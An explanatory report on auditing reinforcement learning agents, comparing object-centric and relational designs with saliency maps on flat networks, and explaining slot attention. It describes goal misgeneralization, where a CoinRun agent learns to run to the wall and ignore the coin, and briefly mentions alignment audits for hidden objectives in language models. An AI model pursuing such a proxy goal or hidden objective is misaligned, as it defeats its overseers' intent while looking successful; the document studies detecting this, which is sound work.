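# Do relational and object-centric architectures make reinforcement learning agents easier to audit?

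## What it means to audit an agent, and what object-based designs change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game or a simulated building. At each step, the agent receives a description of its current situation (the state), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over time, called the return. The agent's policy is the function that turns its observations into actions. Many policies give a probability for every available action, written π(a|s) for action a in state s. Others rank actions by their Q-value. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the Q-value as the expected return from taking an action now and following the policy afterwards.

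A table with one row per state can represent a small problem, but not a game screen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) recounts that since the Deep Q-Network of 2015, most agents have learned directly from pixels, with no step that picks out objects. Such a policy is a flat network, meaning that nothing in its design divides its internal state into separate objects. In an object-centric agent, an object extractor turns the image into a list of objects, and the policy receives a separate representation for each one. Some of these agents also have a relational architecture, a network that computes interactions between pairs of entities with one shared function. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts object-centric representations as a key component of interpretable reinforcement learning. Whether they make an agent easier to inspect depends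 on what the inspection has to find out.

### Four tasks for an auditor

An audit is an inspection meant to find out why an agent acts as it does and whether it will fail in ways its training score does not show. It consists of four tasks: finding shortcuts, predicting what the agent will do in a new state, locating the cause of a failure, and correcting it. In research on language models, the word has a narrower sense. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits Marks and colleagues with the term "alignment audit", meaning a systematic investigation of whether a seemingly well-behaved model has hidden objectives. In a game-playing agent, a hidden objective can come from a coincidence in the training levels.

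A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which the coin was always at the far right of the training levels, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there competently. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The right-hand end had become a shortcut, a cue that predicts reward in training but is not the goal of the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts more generally as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. An auditor cannot detect this shortcut from the training score, because an agent heading for the coin and one heading for the wall earn the same reward on the training levels.

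Prediction is the easiest of the four tasks to measure. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, suggest giving people an explanation and asking them to predict the agent's next action, identify the goal behind its behaviour, or name a change to the state that would make it act differently. They want such tests used alongside the usual ratings of how well people feel they understand, which record opinions. They concede that a next action can be easy to guess and reveals little about a run of several hundred steps. For CoinRun, the most revealing question is whether moving the coin would make the agent turn round.

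An auditor can correctly predict what an agent will do without knowing the cause. Suppose the auditor knows that the agent will run past a coin in the middle of the level. The network may fail to detect a coin away from its usual place, or it may detect the coin and give it no weight, and the agent's behaviour is the same in both cases.

The known correction for CoinRun is more varied training. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over just the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose to make repair the yardstick for explanations in general. In their planned benchmark a language model working as a programmer gets a deliberately broken agent and one explanation tool, and the score is the share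 of lost performance that the repair wins back:

score = (P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

P_post is the agent's performance after the repair, P_broken is its performance with the fault, and P_clean is the performance of an agent without the fault. The benchmark is still a design without results. Rachum and colleagues hypothesize that, for at least one fault, some tool will leave the repairer worse off than no tool. They expect this where a tool confidently reports a symptom that is real but is not the cause.

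### Faithful and usable

That hypothesis depends on the distinction between an explanation being faithful and being usable. A faithful explanation identifies what actually drives the agent's decision, so changing that factor changes the action as predicted. A usable explanation helps a person predict what the agent will do, find its faults or correct it.

An explanation can be usable but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical text classifier with a heat map that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and do better at their task, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer. A study that measured only users' performance would not detect this.

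It is easier to produce the opposite, a description that is perfectly faithful but unusable, such as a printout of every weight in a network. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) reports that even symbolic rules become too complex to read when they have to govern every low-level action. The paper's system, NEXUS, uses rules only to choose between skills, such as surfacing when a submarine runs low on oxygen, and a neural network carries out each skill. An auditor can therefore read why the submarine surfaced, but the rules don't explain its individual movements, such as a swerve to the left on the way up.

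Faithfulness has a simple test, which rests on intervention: a deliberate change to the environment, an object, a concept or an activation, made to see whether the action changes. Say an explanation names feature X as the driver of an action in state s and lists feature Y as irrelevant. The auditor prepares a copy of s in which only X differs, and another in which only Y differs, and compares the action probabilities before and after. A convenient measure of the difference is

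D(s, s′) = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π(a|s′)|

which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. If the explanation is faithful, D should be large for the change to X and close to 0 for the change to Y. Both halves matter, since an explanation that blamed every feature at once could never fail on Y.

In *Would this change your answer?*, a study of language models, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) count an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by at most 15. They leave out the cases in between. In one of their cases, a model misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

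The test has several limits. If two cues are each enough to trigger an action, changing only one has no effect, so a cue that does influence the agent looks irrelevant. An edit can also create a screen that the game never produces, and the agent may then be reacting to the screen's unfamiliarity. Passing the test in one state is also weak evidence about the next, which is one reason why Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness judged by degree for particular models, tasks and regions of input, instead of as a single yes or no. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers measure it through different proxies and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

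### One scene, as pixels and as objects

Suppose a 10 × 10 grid contains only a walker, a coin and a door. If each cell has a red, a green and a blue value, a flat network receives 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 numbers. An object extractor might reduce these to 12 by giving each of the three objects four attributes: column, row, kind, and whether it is active (the coin is active until taken, the door when open). The objects form three pairs, which are walker and coin, walker and door, and coin and door.

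Suppose the walker is in column 3, the coin in column 9 and the door in column 10, all in the same row, and the coin was beside the door throughout training. The policy moves right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. The auditor moves the coin to column 1, which for the object-centric agent means changing one number from 9 to 1. The probabilities don't change, so D = 0, and any explanation that named the coin was wrong. The auditor then puts the coin back and moves the door to column 1. Now the agent goes left with probability 0.9, and D = 0.8. From these two edits, the auditor learns that the agent follows the door rather than the coin, which is a CoinRun-style shortcut.

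The same experiment works on the flat network. The auditor repaints two cells, which changes at most six of the 300 numbers, and watches the output. Moving a coin requires control of the environment but no special architecture, so claims for object-centric designs that rely on such experiments deserve less weight. The design does change how an auditor thinks of moving the coin in the first place, and what the auditor can inspect between the screen and the action. The 300 numbers form 44,850 pairs, nearly all of them meaningless, while the objects form only three.

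| Auditor's question | Flat network (300 numbers) | Object-centric agent (12 numbers, three pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the coin's position matter? | Repaint two cells, compare the outputs | Change the coin's column or row, compare the outputs |
| Does the colour of the empty cells matter? | Recolour them and compare | It cannot affect the policy directly, only through an error in the extractor |
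| Did the agent take the coin for something else? | The design offers no entry to look up | Read the coin's "kind" |
| Does the door matter by itself, or only its distance from the walker? | Redraw many screens with the distance held fixed | Shift both objects together; if the network computes a value for the pair, alter that too |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* warns that an extractor invites shortcuts if it passes on too much, and may discard details the task needs if it compresses too much. A short list of objects also doesn't guarantee a sensible policy. The object-centric agent in the grid ignored the coin's column, even though it was one of the agent's 12 inputs.

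### Where the designs came from

Object-based descriptions entered reinforcement learning well before deep networks did. Dzeroski, De Raedt and Driessens (2001), in *Relational Reinforcement Learning*, used structural representations so that an agent could abstract from a particular goal and reuse what it had learned in more complex situations. Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, described a taxi on a grid through classes of objects and relations such as touchN(taxi, wall), which is true when a wall lies directly north of the taxi. One rule, that driving north has no effect when touchN is true, covers every wall on the map, whereas a conventional model treats the obstruction as a property of each separate location. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to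 neural networks. Their network learns its relations as unnamed weights, so an auditor can't look up what a relation means, as they could with touchN. Each of its entities is a location in the processed image, which may not correspond to an object. Later agents such as SMORL and OCARL, which *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists among others, apply the same kind of attention-based network to representations of whole objects, and NEXUS also reintroduces written rules. Saulières points out that the main motive behind relational methods was performance and generalisation, with explaining behaviour a secondary benefit.

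### Readable by design, and what it may cost

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the general case for building readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. An explanation added afterwards is typically a second model that imitates the first. The imitation is imperfect, since a perfect one could replace the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong one time in ten, and the user does not know which time. Even good agreement is little evidence that the two models work the same way. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that uses race could match the predictions well and still misrepresent how the model works. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement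 Learning*, an earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's, make a related point about distillation, which trains a simple model such as a decision tree to copy a network's choices. They note that the tree explains the copy and not the original policy. Rudin also criticizes saliency maps, heat maps of the image regions that influence an output, because they show which regions matter but not how the network uses them.

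Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicts re-offending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm made at most 1% difference, but being able to read the models and reprocess the data brought significant improvements.

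The data in these examples have naturally meaningful features, such as "prior offences", and Rudin says the argument is strongest for structured data of this kind. Game screens lack such features, since the red value of a single pixel has no natural meaning. An object extractor can be seen as an attempt to create meaningful features from pixels so that the argument can apply to game screens too. Interpretable reinforcement learning was still far from solved in 2021, when *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) listed it among ten open challenges.

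The usual reply is that constraining a design reduces performance. Rudin partly agrees, accepting that readable models take more computation and expertise to build. Reinforcement learning adds further drawbacks. Milani and colleagues describe a method that trains a "soft" decision tree but loses performance when converting it to an ordinary one. According to *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, earlier object-centric agents that learn a model of their environment needed long random exploration, supervised learning or pre-training on outside data, which limit their generality and sample efficiency. *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports delicate trade-offs between performance and transparency, but maintains that faithful explanations must come from the architecture. Emunds and colleagues find NEXUS competitive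 with ordinary deep agents, but they give every agent in the comparison ready-made object descriptions, so their result doesn't account for the added difficulty of extracting objects from pixels.

Jacovi and Goldberg raise a different objection. They argue that a claim that a model is inherently interpretable must be verified with the same tests that apply to explanations added afterwards. Attention mechanisms were once considered inherently interpretable, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

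For an object-centric agent with a relational architecture, the claim divides into links that an auditor can test separately:

pixels → objects → relations → action

The extractor produces the objects, either as slots (a fixed number of learned vectors, each meant to hold one object) or by reading them from a simulator's memory. The shared function computes a relation for each pair of objects. The last stage turns objects and relations into action probabilities, in some agents through a concept bottleneck, a layer of named quantities that all information to the decision must pass through. One stage working correctly doesn't guarantee that the others do. A correct rule about nearby enemies will misfire if the extractor puts the enemy in the wrong place. But an auditor can inspect what passes between the stages. For example, the agent will run past the coin to the wall whether the extractor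 misses the coin or the policy ignores it. The auditor can tell these failures apart by checking whether the object list includes the coin at the moment the agent passes it.

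## Saliency maps on flat networks and how they fail

A flat network has no list of objects for an auditor to check. To find out why an agent with this kind of network ran past the coin, the auditor can analyse its internal activations or score each part of the screen by its influence on the output. This scoring is called post hoc attribution, and saliency maps display the results.

### Three ways to compute a map

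The simplest map comes from derivatives. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to the Q-value. In symbols, the Q-value of action a in state s under the policy π is:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s, a, π]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards from this step onward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A deep network estimates Q from the pixels. Close to a given screen s₀, the estimate is roughly a linear function of the pixel values:

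Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s = s₀

The vector w has one entry per pixel value. A large entry marks a pixel where a tiny change in brightness would move the estimate a lot. The method is called Jacobian saliency because the derivatives of all the outputs form a matrix called the Jacobian. The definition is exact and the map takes little compute, but Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found such maps hard to interpret. They note that changing a screen in the direction of the derivative tends to produce an image unlike any real one.

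Their own method, perturbation saliency, blurs a small patch of the screen and measures how far the policy moves:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

S = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

I is the current frame and A is a blurred copy of it. The mask M is strongest at the chosen pixel and fades out over several pixels, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel, so I′ is the original frame with one soft-edged blurred spot. The vector z holds the network's raw action scores, which a final step turns into probabilities. If blurring the ball changes the scores for two actions from (2, 0) to (1, 1), then S = ½(1 + 1) = 1 at that spot. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 × 80 frame, which takes 256 blurred copies. They chose a blur because a grey square would add edges and colours, while a blur mostly makes the ball's position less certain. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based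 Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares this method with three others that alter the image differently, for example by covering patches or applying random masks.

Object saliency, which Li and colleagues introduced, removes a whole object at a time. A template matcher slides a small hand-made picture of each kind of object across the screen to find where it occurs. The method then paints over one object o in the background colour, giving a new screen s_o, and compares the Q-values:

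w_o = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

A positive value means the network predicts a higher return with the object present, and a negative value means it predicts a lower one. Suppose the Q-value of moving right is 5.0 in the grid with the walker, the coin and the door. It falls to 4.9 without the coin and to 2.0 without the door, so the coin scores 0.1 and the door 3.0.

Object saliency gives object-level explanations of a network that has no object-level structure. The template matcher is part of the explanation method, and the agent never uses it, even though the scores resemble output from an object-centric agent. Li and colleagues' example map comes from an ordinary Double DQN, a flat network playing Ms. Pac-Man. The network in the grid might respond only to a dark vertical edge near the right-hand border. Painting over the door would remove that edge too, so the map would still give the door a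 score of 3.0.

### From maps to stories about agents

Greydanus and colleagues showed that a saliency map can expose a shortcut. They trained agents to imitate a strong player in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that revealed the player's most likely action. Control agents got random hint pixels. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the experimenters could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly showed the difference in all three games. This was a favourable case because the experimenters had planted the cue and knew where to look.

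Most interpretations of saliency maps can't be checked against a planted answer. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so the ball can bounce behind it. Greydanus and colleagues also mapped the critic, the part of the network that estimates future return. They saw the far left of the wall light up on the map and stay lit for the next 70 frames, and concluded that the agent enters a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

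In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers had tested such conclusions. They searched 90 papers that cited the original descriptions of Jacobian, perturbation, object or attention-based maps. Eleven of these papers used maps as evidence about an agent, making 46 claims in total. The papers took the bright regions to be the agent's focus in all 46 claims, and went on to explain its behaviour in 40. Only 3 claims had further experimental support.

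In one of those three, visualisations suggested that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had not learned to surface when oxygen ran low. The researchers ran more games and found that suffocation was the main cause of death. In another, researchers put an extra pellet beside a Ms. Pac-Man agent's usual route, and the agent did not collect it, which suggested that it had memorised the route. Other claims were hard to test. One paper reported that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would refute this. They recommend a fixed form for such claims, so that an experimenter can check each part: a named concept is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a particular representation, which results in a particular behaviour.

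### Changing the game instead of the pixels

A game program stores the current game state, such as the ball's position, the score and the remaining bricks, and draws the screen from it. Blurring part of the screen or painting over an object alters the picture after the program has drawn it, so the result may be a screen that the game could never produce. Changing the pixels also doesn't necessarily change what the explanation is about. For example, a tunnel that has been blurred on the screen is still open in the game state.

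Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the game state and let the program redraw the screen. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games with adjustable settings. They wanted changes that left the concept under study intact. Mirroring the brick wall moves the tunnel, but it is still a tunnel, so an agent that has learned about tunnels should give a similar saliency map. They warn against "fat-hand" interventions, which accidentally alter other relevant things. Teleporting the player, for example, changes its distance to everything else.

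In the coin grid, object saliency measures how the agent responds when the door is painted over. That leaves a level with no exit, which the agent never saw in training. The auditor wants to know how the agent responds when the door is moved to column 1, which would give a level the game could have generated.

### Tunnels, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues used A2C, a standard algorithm, to train agents with flat convolutional networks, then ran three tests on them. For each test, they computed Jacobian, perturbation and object saliency maps.

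In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues tested the claim that the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and aims for it. They moved the bricks sideways, tunnel included. If the claim held in general, the brightness on the tunnel should have moved with it almost unchanged. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern of brightness still did not move with the tunnel. It had depended heavily on where the tunnel was. The agent may still have learned to exploit tunnels in one place, but the map was not evidence that it had a general concept of a tunnel.

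The score test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and made it count down. Reward fell by different amounts, typically because the agent died early. Yet under all four changes, the score's brightness on the object map varied over time much as it did in the unaltered game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency was between 0.041 and 0.274.

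Atrey and colleagues call all but one of these correlations insignificant, but they report p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The correlations are better described as weak. Even 0.274 corresponds to less than 8% of the variance, and the p-values appear to treat 1,000 successive moments of play as independent. Perturbation maps did no better, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.02, while the Jacobian maps reached 0.286. The maps correctly marked the score display as important, since altering it hurt the agent's performance. But an auditor could not have told from the maps which alterations would be harmful, or what the agent used the score for.

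The third test examined whether the agent playing Amidar had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them, since enemies seemed to brighten on the saliency maps as they approached the player. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, object saliency had no consistent relationship with distance across the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer and farther away, the correlations lay between −0.063 and 0.039, none distinguishable from zero. On the perturbation maps, all five enemies were slightly brighter when closer in ordinary play, with correlations of about −0.2 to −0.3. Under intervention, the relationship survived for only one enemy, and weakly (−0.126), so an auditor who had only watched ordinary play would have found a real pattern but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

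The enemy test compares saliency maps with the distances to enemies, so it doesn't establish whether the agent avoids nearby enemies. An agent could dodge well even if its saliency maps didn't vary with distance. Atrey and colleagues also studied only two games and call their choice of model arbitrary. Their results show that plausible readings of saliency maps can be wrong, but two games are too few to establish how often.

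The most relevant result for object-based designs is that object saliency failed along with the pixel methods. Its explanations were misleading even though they correctly labeled the score and the enemies, so explaining decisions in terms of objects is not enough. Atrey and colleagues tested only flat networks, so their results don't show whether an agent that actually computes its decisions from objects would do better.

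Maps can still be useful for forming hypotheses, which is how Atrey and colleagues recommend using them. Few people would have thought to tamper with Amidar's score display if the map had not highlighted it. Similarly, in Ms. Pac-Man, Greydanus and colleagues' maps suggested that several half-trained agents weren't tracking the ghosts, so they checked the rewards and found that the agent received zero, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it.

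### What evaluations in 2025 and 2026 add

These experiments used agents and methods from before 2020. More recent work has clarified what a map can explain but has not produced a way to confirm that a map of a learned agent is correct.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish explaining an agent's behaviour from explaining predictions about its return. They imagine a car that follows only the arrows on road signs. The distances printed beside the arrows help predict the journey time but don't affect where the car turns. A saliency map computed from Q-values explains predictions about return. Suppose moving right has a Q-value of 5 and moving left has 3, and painting over the door lowers them to 2 and 0. The door scores 3 on the object map because each Q-value falls by 3, but the agent moves right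 either way.

Beechey and colleagues also object to filling in missing information with a placeholder, because an agent cannot be expected to treat the placeholder as "unknown" unless it was trained to. They instead average the policy over the states the agent visits that match the known features. They then assign credit to each feature using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could become known.

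Shapley values give credit to both cues when either would be enough by itself, a case in which changing one cue at a time misleads. Suppose that an agent always turns right if it sees either the arrow or the distance, and turns right with probability 0.5 if it sees neither. Revealing the arrow first raises the probability by 0.5, while revealing it after the distance adds nothing. The arrow's Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.25, and the distance gets the same. The drawback is that an exact calculation needs every subset of features, which means 8 subsets for three whole objects, 4,096 for the 12 numbers describing them, and about 10⁹⁰ for the grid's 300 pixel values. Sampling can approximate the answer, but representing the scene as objects has the practical advantage of a shorter list of features.

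Saliency maps are difficult to check because nobody knows independently how the network reaches its decisions. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) start instead with a machine whose workings are fully known. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console as differentiable software, which exactly matched a reference emulator's memory and pixels on 64 games. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the ordinary derivative of the screen with respect to the joystick is exactly zero because the cannon's position is a whole number and an infinitesimal push does not shift it. A map built on that derivative would wrongly show that the joystick has no effect on the screen. A smoothed version of the derivative correctly put all of its weight on the cannon. However, this example concerns the console, and Maier and colleagues have not yet ranked attribution methods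 or studied a learned agent.

Two 2026 studies of robot policies trained by imitation, without rewards, are consistent with Atrey's tests. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) reports that a policy without memory gave maps closer to human intuition than two policies that use past observations, but those two coped better with changes to the background. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined the attention maps of two large robot models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, and then covered parts of the image while the robots worked. In both models, the most strongly weighted patches overlapped more with the robot and the objects together than with the objects alone. Hiding the target object lowered π0.5's success rate by about 76 percentage points, more than hiding any other region. OpenVLA's success rate fell by 69 points when the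 robot's body was hidden and by 48 when the target was. Covering a region is still a pixel-level change, so part of each drop may come from the image looking unfamiliar to the model.

The best recent evidence in favour of maps comes from Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They don't interpret single frames. They add up the saliency inside each object, average it over 50 screens and compare agents on the same screens, so an object's size or colour can't explain a difference between agents. In Breakout, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, but only about 20% in those trained with A2C and PPO. Beylier and colleagues then changed the bricks' colour and measured the relative change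 in reward:

Δr = (r_changed − r_original) / r_original

Δr approached −1, an almost complete collapse, for DQN and QR-DQN, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any agent. Three other saliency methods also gave heavy weight to the bricks.

This is a successful prediction about behaviour, which most of the 46 claims in Atrey's survey lacked, but it is fairly coarse. The four algorithms fall into two families that differ in other ways, so the maps may reflect the cause of the fragility without identifying it. In a custom version of Pong, the same approach found saliency on a second ball that earned no reward, and agents still sometimes went for that ball when they could reach only one of the two.

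The method requires someone to decide what the objects are and label their pixels. Every object must appear in each test screen, and the objects must not overlap. Beylier and colleagues warn that the choice of labels can bias the result and hide relations such as distance, which are harder to label than a ball or a paddle. They suggest automatic segmentation as a remedy. An object-centric agent faces the same problem earlier, because it has to divide the pixels into objects before it can act.

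## How slot attention separates pixels into objects

Slot attention is the dominant method for dividing an image into objects. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) designed it in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* so that it can learn from images alone, without anyone marking where the objects are.

### From image features to slots

A convolutional network first turns the image into N feature vectors, x₁ to x_N, each describing a small region and its position. The slots are K vectors, z₁ to z_K, which start as random draws from a single distribution. All slots share the same learned weights, so any slot can hold any object. The coin may be in slot 3 on one run and in slot 1 on the next, so the auditor has to work out which slot holds which object on each run.

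The algorithm refines the slots over several rounds. A round begins with a score for every pairing of a feature i with a slot j:

M_ij = k(x_i) · q(z_j) / √d

Here k and q are learned linear maps that bring features and slots to a common length d. The score is high when the two mapped vectors point in similar directions. A softmax then turns the scores into shares:

p_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il)

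The sum runs over the slots, so the shares of each feature add up to 1, and a slot can increase its share only by reducing the others'. This competition pushes slots towards different objects. Ordinary attention normalises over the features instead, which would allow every slot to attend to the same conspicuous region.

Each slot then collects a weighted mean of the features, where v is another learned linear map:

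w_ij = p_ij / Σ_l p_lj

u_j = Σ_i w_ij v(x_i)

Finally, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network with learned gates, blends the slot's old value with the new information:

z_j ← GRU(z_j, u_j)

Locatello and colleagues used three rounds of attention during training. After the first, a slot typically covered parts of several objects, but by the second it had begun to specialise in one.

None of these steps defines an object. In the version that learns without labels, the training signal is reconstruction. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture c_j and a mask m_j, and adds the masked pictures together:

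Î = Σ_j m_j ⊙ c_j

loss = ‖I − Î‖²

The masks add up to 1 at each pixel. The decoder has to redraw the whole image I from a few short vectors, and on simple scenes the most efficient way to do this is usually to put one object in each slot. On computer-drawn scenes of up to six solid shapes, the masks scored 98.8% against the true outlines, where 0 is chance and 100% is a perfect match.

Little of the grouping depends on what these components learn. In *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026) removed the learned maps and the GRU, leaving only the competition and the weighted mean. The remaining procedure is close to soft k-means, a standard way of sorting points into clusters. On a set of photographs, its masks overlapped the true objects by 37.4% on average, against 38.3% for full slot attention. Both versions used features from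 a large pretrained vision network, so most of the useful learning had already happened there. This was one dataset, but it suggests that a slot is a cluster of features that resemble each other. Such a cluster doesn't have to move or matter as a unit, so a yellow coin and the yellow door behind it could easily form one cluster.

### Two slots and three features

Suppose the image has only three features: the coin, an ambiguous region in the middle, and the door. Slot A has mostly settled on the coin and slot B on the door. The three features' scores for A and B are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2).

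| Feature | Score for A, B | A's share | B's share | Weight in A's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Door | 0, 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

Slot A's share of the coin is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88. A's three shares add up to 1.5, and dividing each by 1.5 gives the weights in the last column. The ambiguous middle feature therefore supplies a third of slot A's new content, and the door supplies another 8%. If v returned each feature's column (1, 2 or 3), A's update would be 0.59 × 1 + 0.33 × 2 + 0.08 × 3 = 1.49, which puts the coin half a column too far to the right.

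A mask drawn in shades of grey would show the auditor A's shares of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. Masks often use flat colours instead, with each region assigned to the slot with the largest share. The coin would then belong to A and the door to B, hiding the door's contribution to A. Neither picture shows the weights after normalisation or what v extracted from each feature. The features are also slightly blurred, because a convolutional network computes each one from a patch of the image that can extend past the object's edge. So a mask can cover exactly the coin even though the slot's vector contains information about the door beside it.

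Normalisation can even give a large update to a slot whose mask is almost black. If a slot C has a share of only 0.01 in each of the three features, dividing by the total of 0.03 gives it weights of one third each, so its update is as large as A's. In *Dual-State Slot Attention*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) identify this as a problem in video. When an object passes behind another, its slot has only weak shares left, and normalisation scales them up until the slot fills with features of other objects. They address this by multiplying each weight by the square root of the raw share, which would cut C's weights from 0.33 to 0.03. Removing normalisation altogether failed in the simplified version that Joy and colleagues studied, where slots shrank towards zero until only a few were active.

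### Splits, merges and swaps

The designer chooses the number of slots before training. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule as the largest number of objects expected in a scene, plus one for the background. The choice affects behaviour as well as masks. In *DynaSlots* (2026), a robot manipulation system, six slots worked best. Success fell by about 6 percentage points with four slots, which were too few to separate the scene, and by about 3 with eight, which broke objects into fragments. Locatello and colleagues' module can run with more slots than it had in training, and it learned to leave spare slots empty on simple scenes, so the limit is somewhat flexible. But the designer still has to know how many objects to expect, and fragmentation in video was still a research problem in March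 2026, when *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* addressed it.

Merging is worse for an auditor than splitting, because when two enemies share a slot, the auditor cannot edit one and leave the other unchanged. Nath, Subbaraj and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels*, warn that objects of similar colour always end up in the same slot. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) reports a related failure in SlotMIM, a method that assigns each image patch to one of 512 learned prototypes. Two objects of the same category match the same prototype, so they share one representation. The reverse problem, two slots on one object, can also persist because slots that become similar during the rounds are hard to separate again, as *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (2023) points out.

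In one of five training runs on a dataset of block shapes, Locatello and colleagues' model cut the image into stripes. The high reconstruction error made this failure easy to detect, and they left the run out of their average. The model also typically spread a uniform background across all the slots, which is harder to notice. They consider this harmless for separating objects, and it probably is, but it matters for an audit because a trace of the empty cells' colour may then reach the policy inside the coin's vector.

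Segmentation scores don't reliably reveal these problems. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) describes a robot task in which the score depended mostly on the large, easily segmented arm and very little on the small cube the robot had to move. In Joy and colleagues' comparison, the variant whose slots had collapsed scored highest on a popular metric that ignores the background, with 0.50 compared with 0.19 for full slot attention. A separate score for each object that matters to the task is more useful to an auditor.

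In video, each slot should also follow the same object from frame to frame. Slots have no fixed order, so an extractor that starts afresh on each frame may put the coin in slot 2 in one frame and slot 4 in the next. Vakhitov and colleagues reduce this switching by starting each frame's slots from the previous frame's values. Tran and colleagues argue that a conflict remains, because a single vector must change with the object's appearance to redraw it accurately but stay stable to track its identity. Slots then tend to swap objects during fast motion or when one object hides another. Tran and colleagues give each slot one vector for appearance and another for identity, and report better segmentation and tracking on synthetic and real video.

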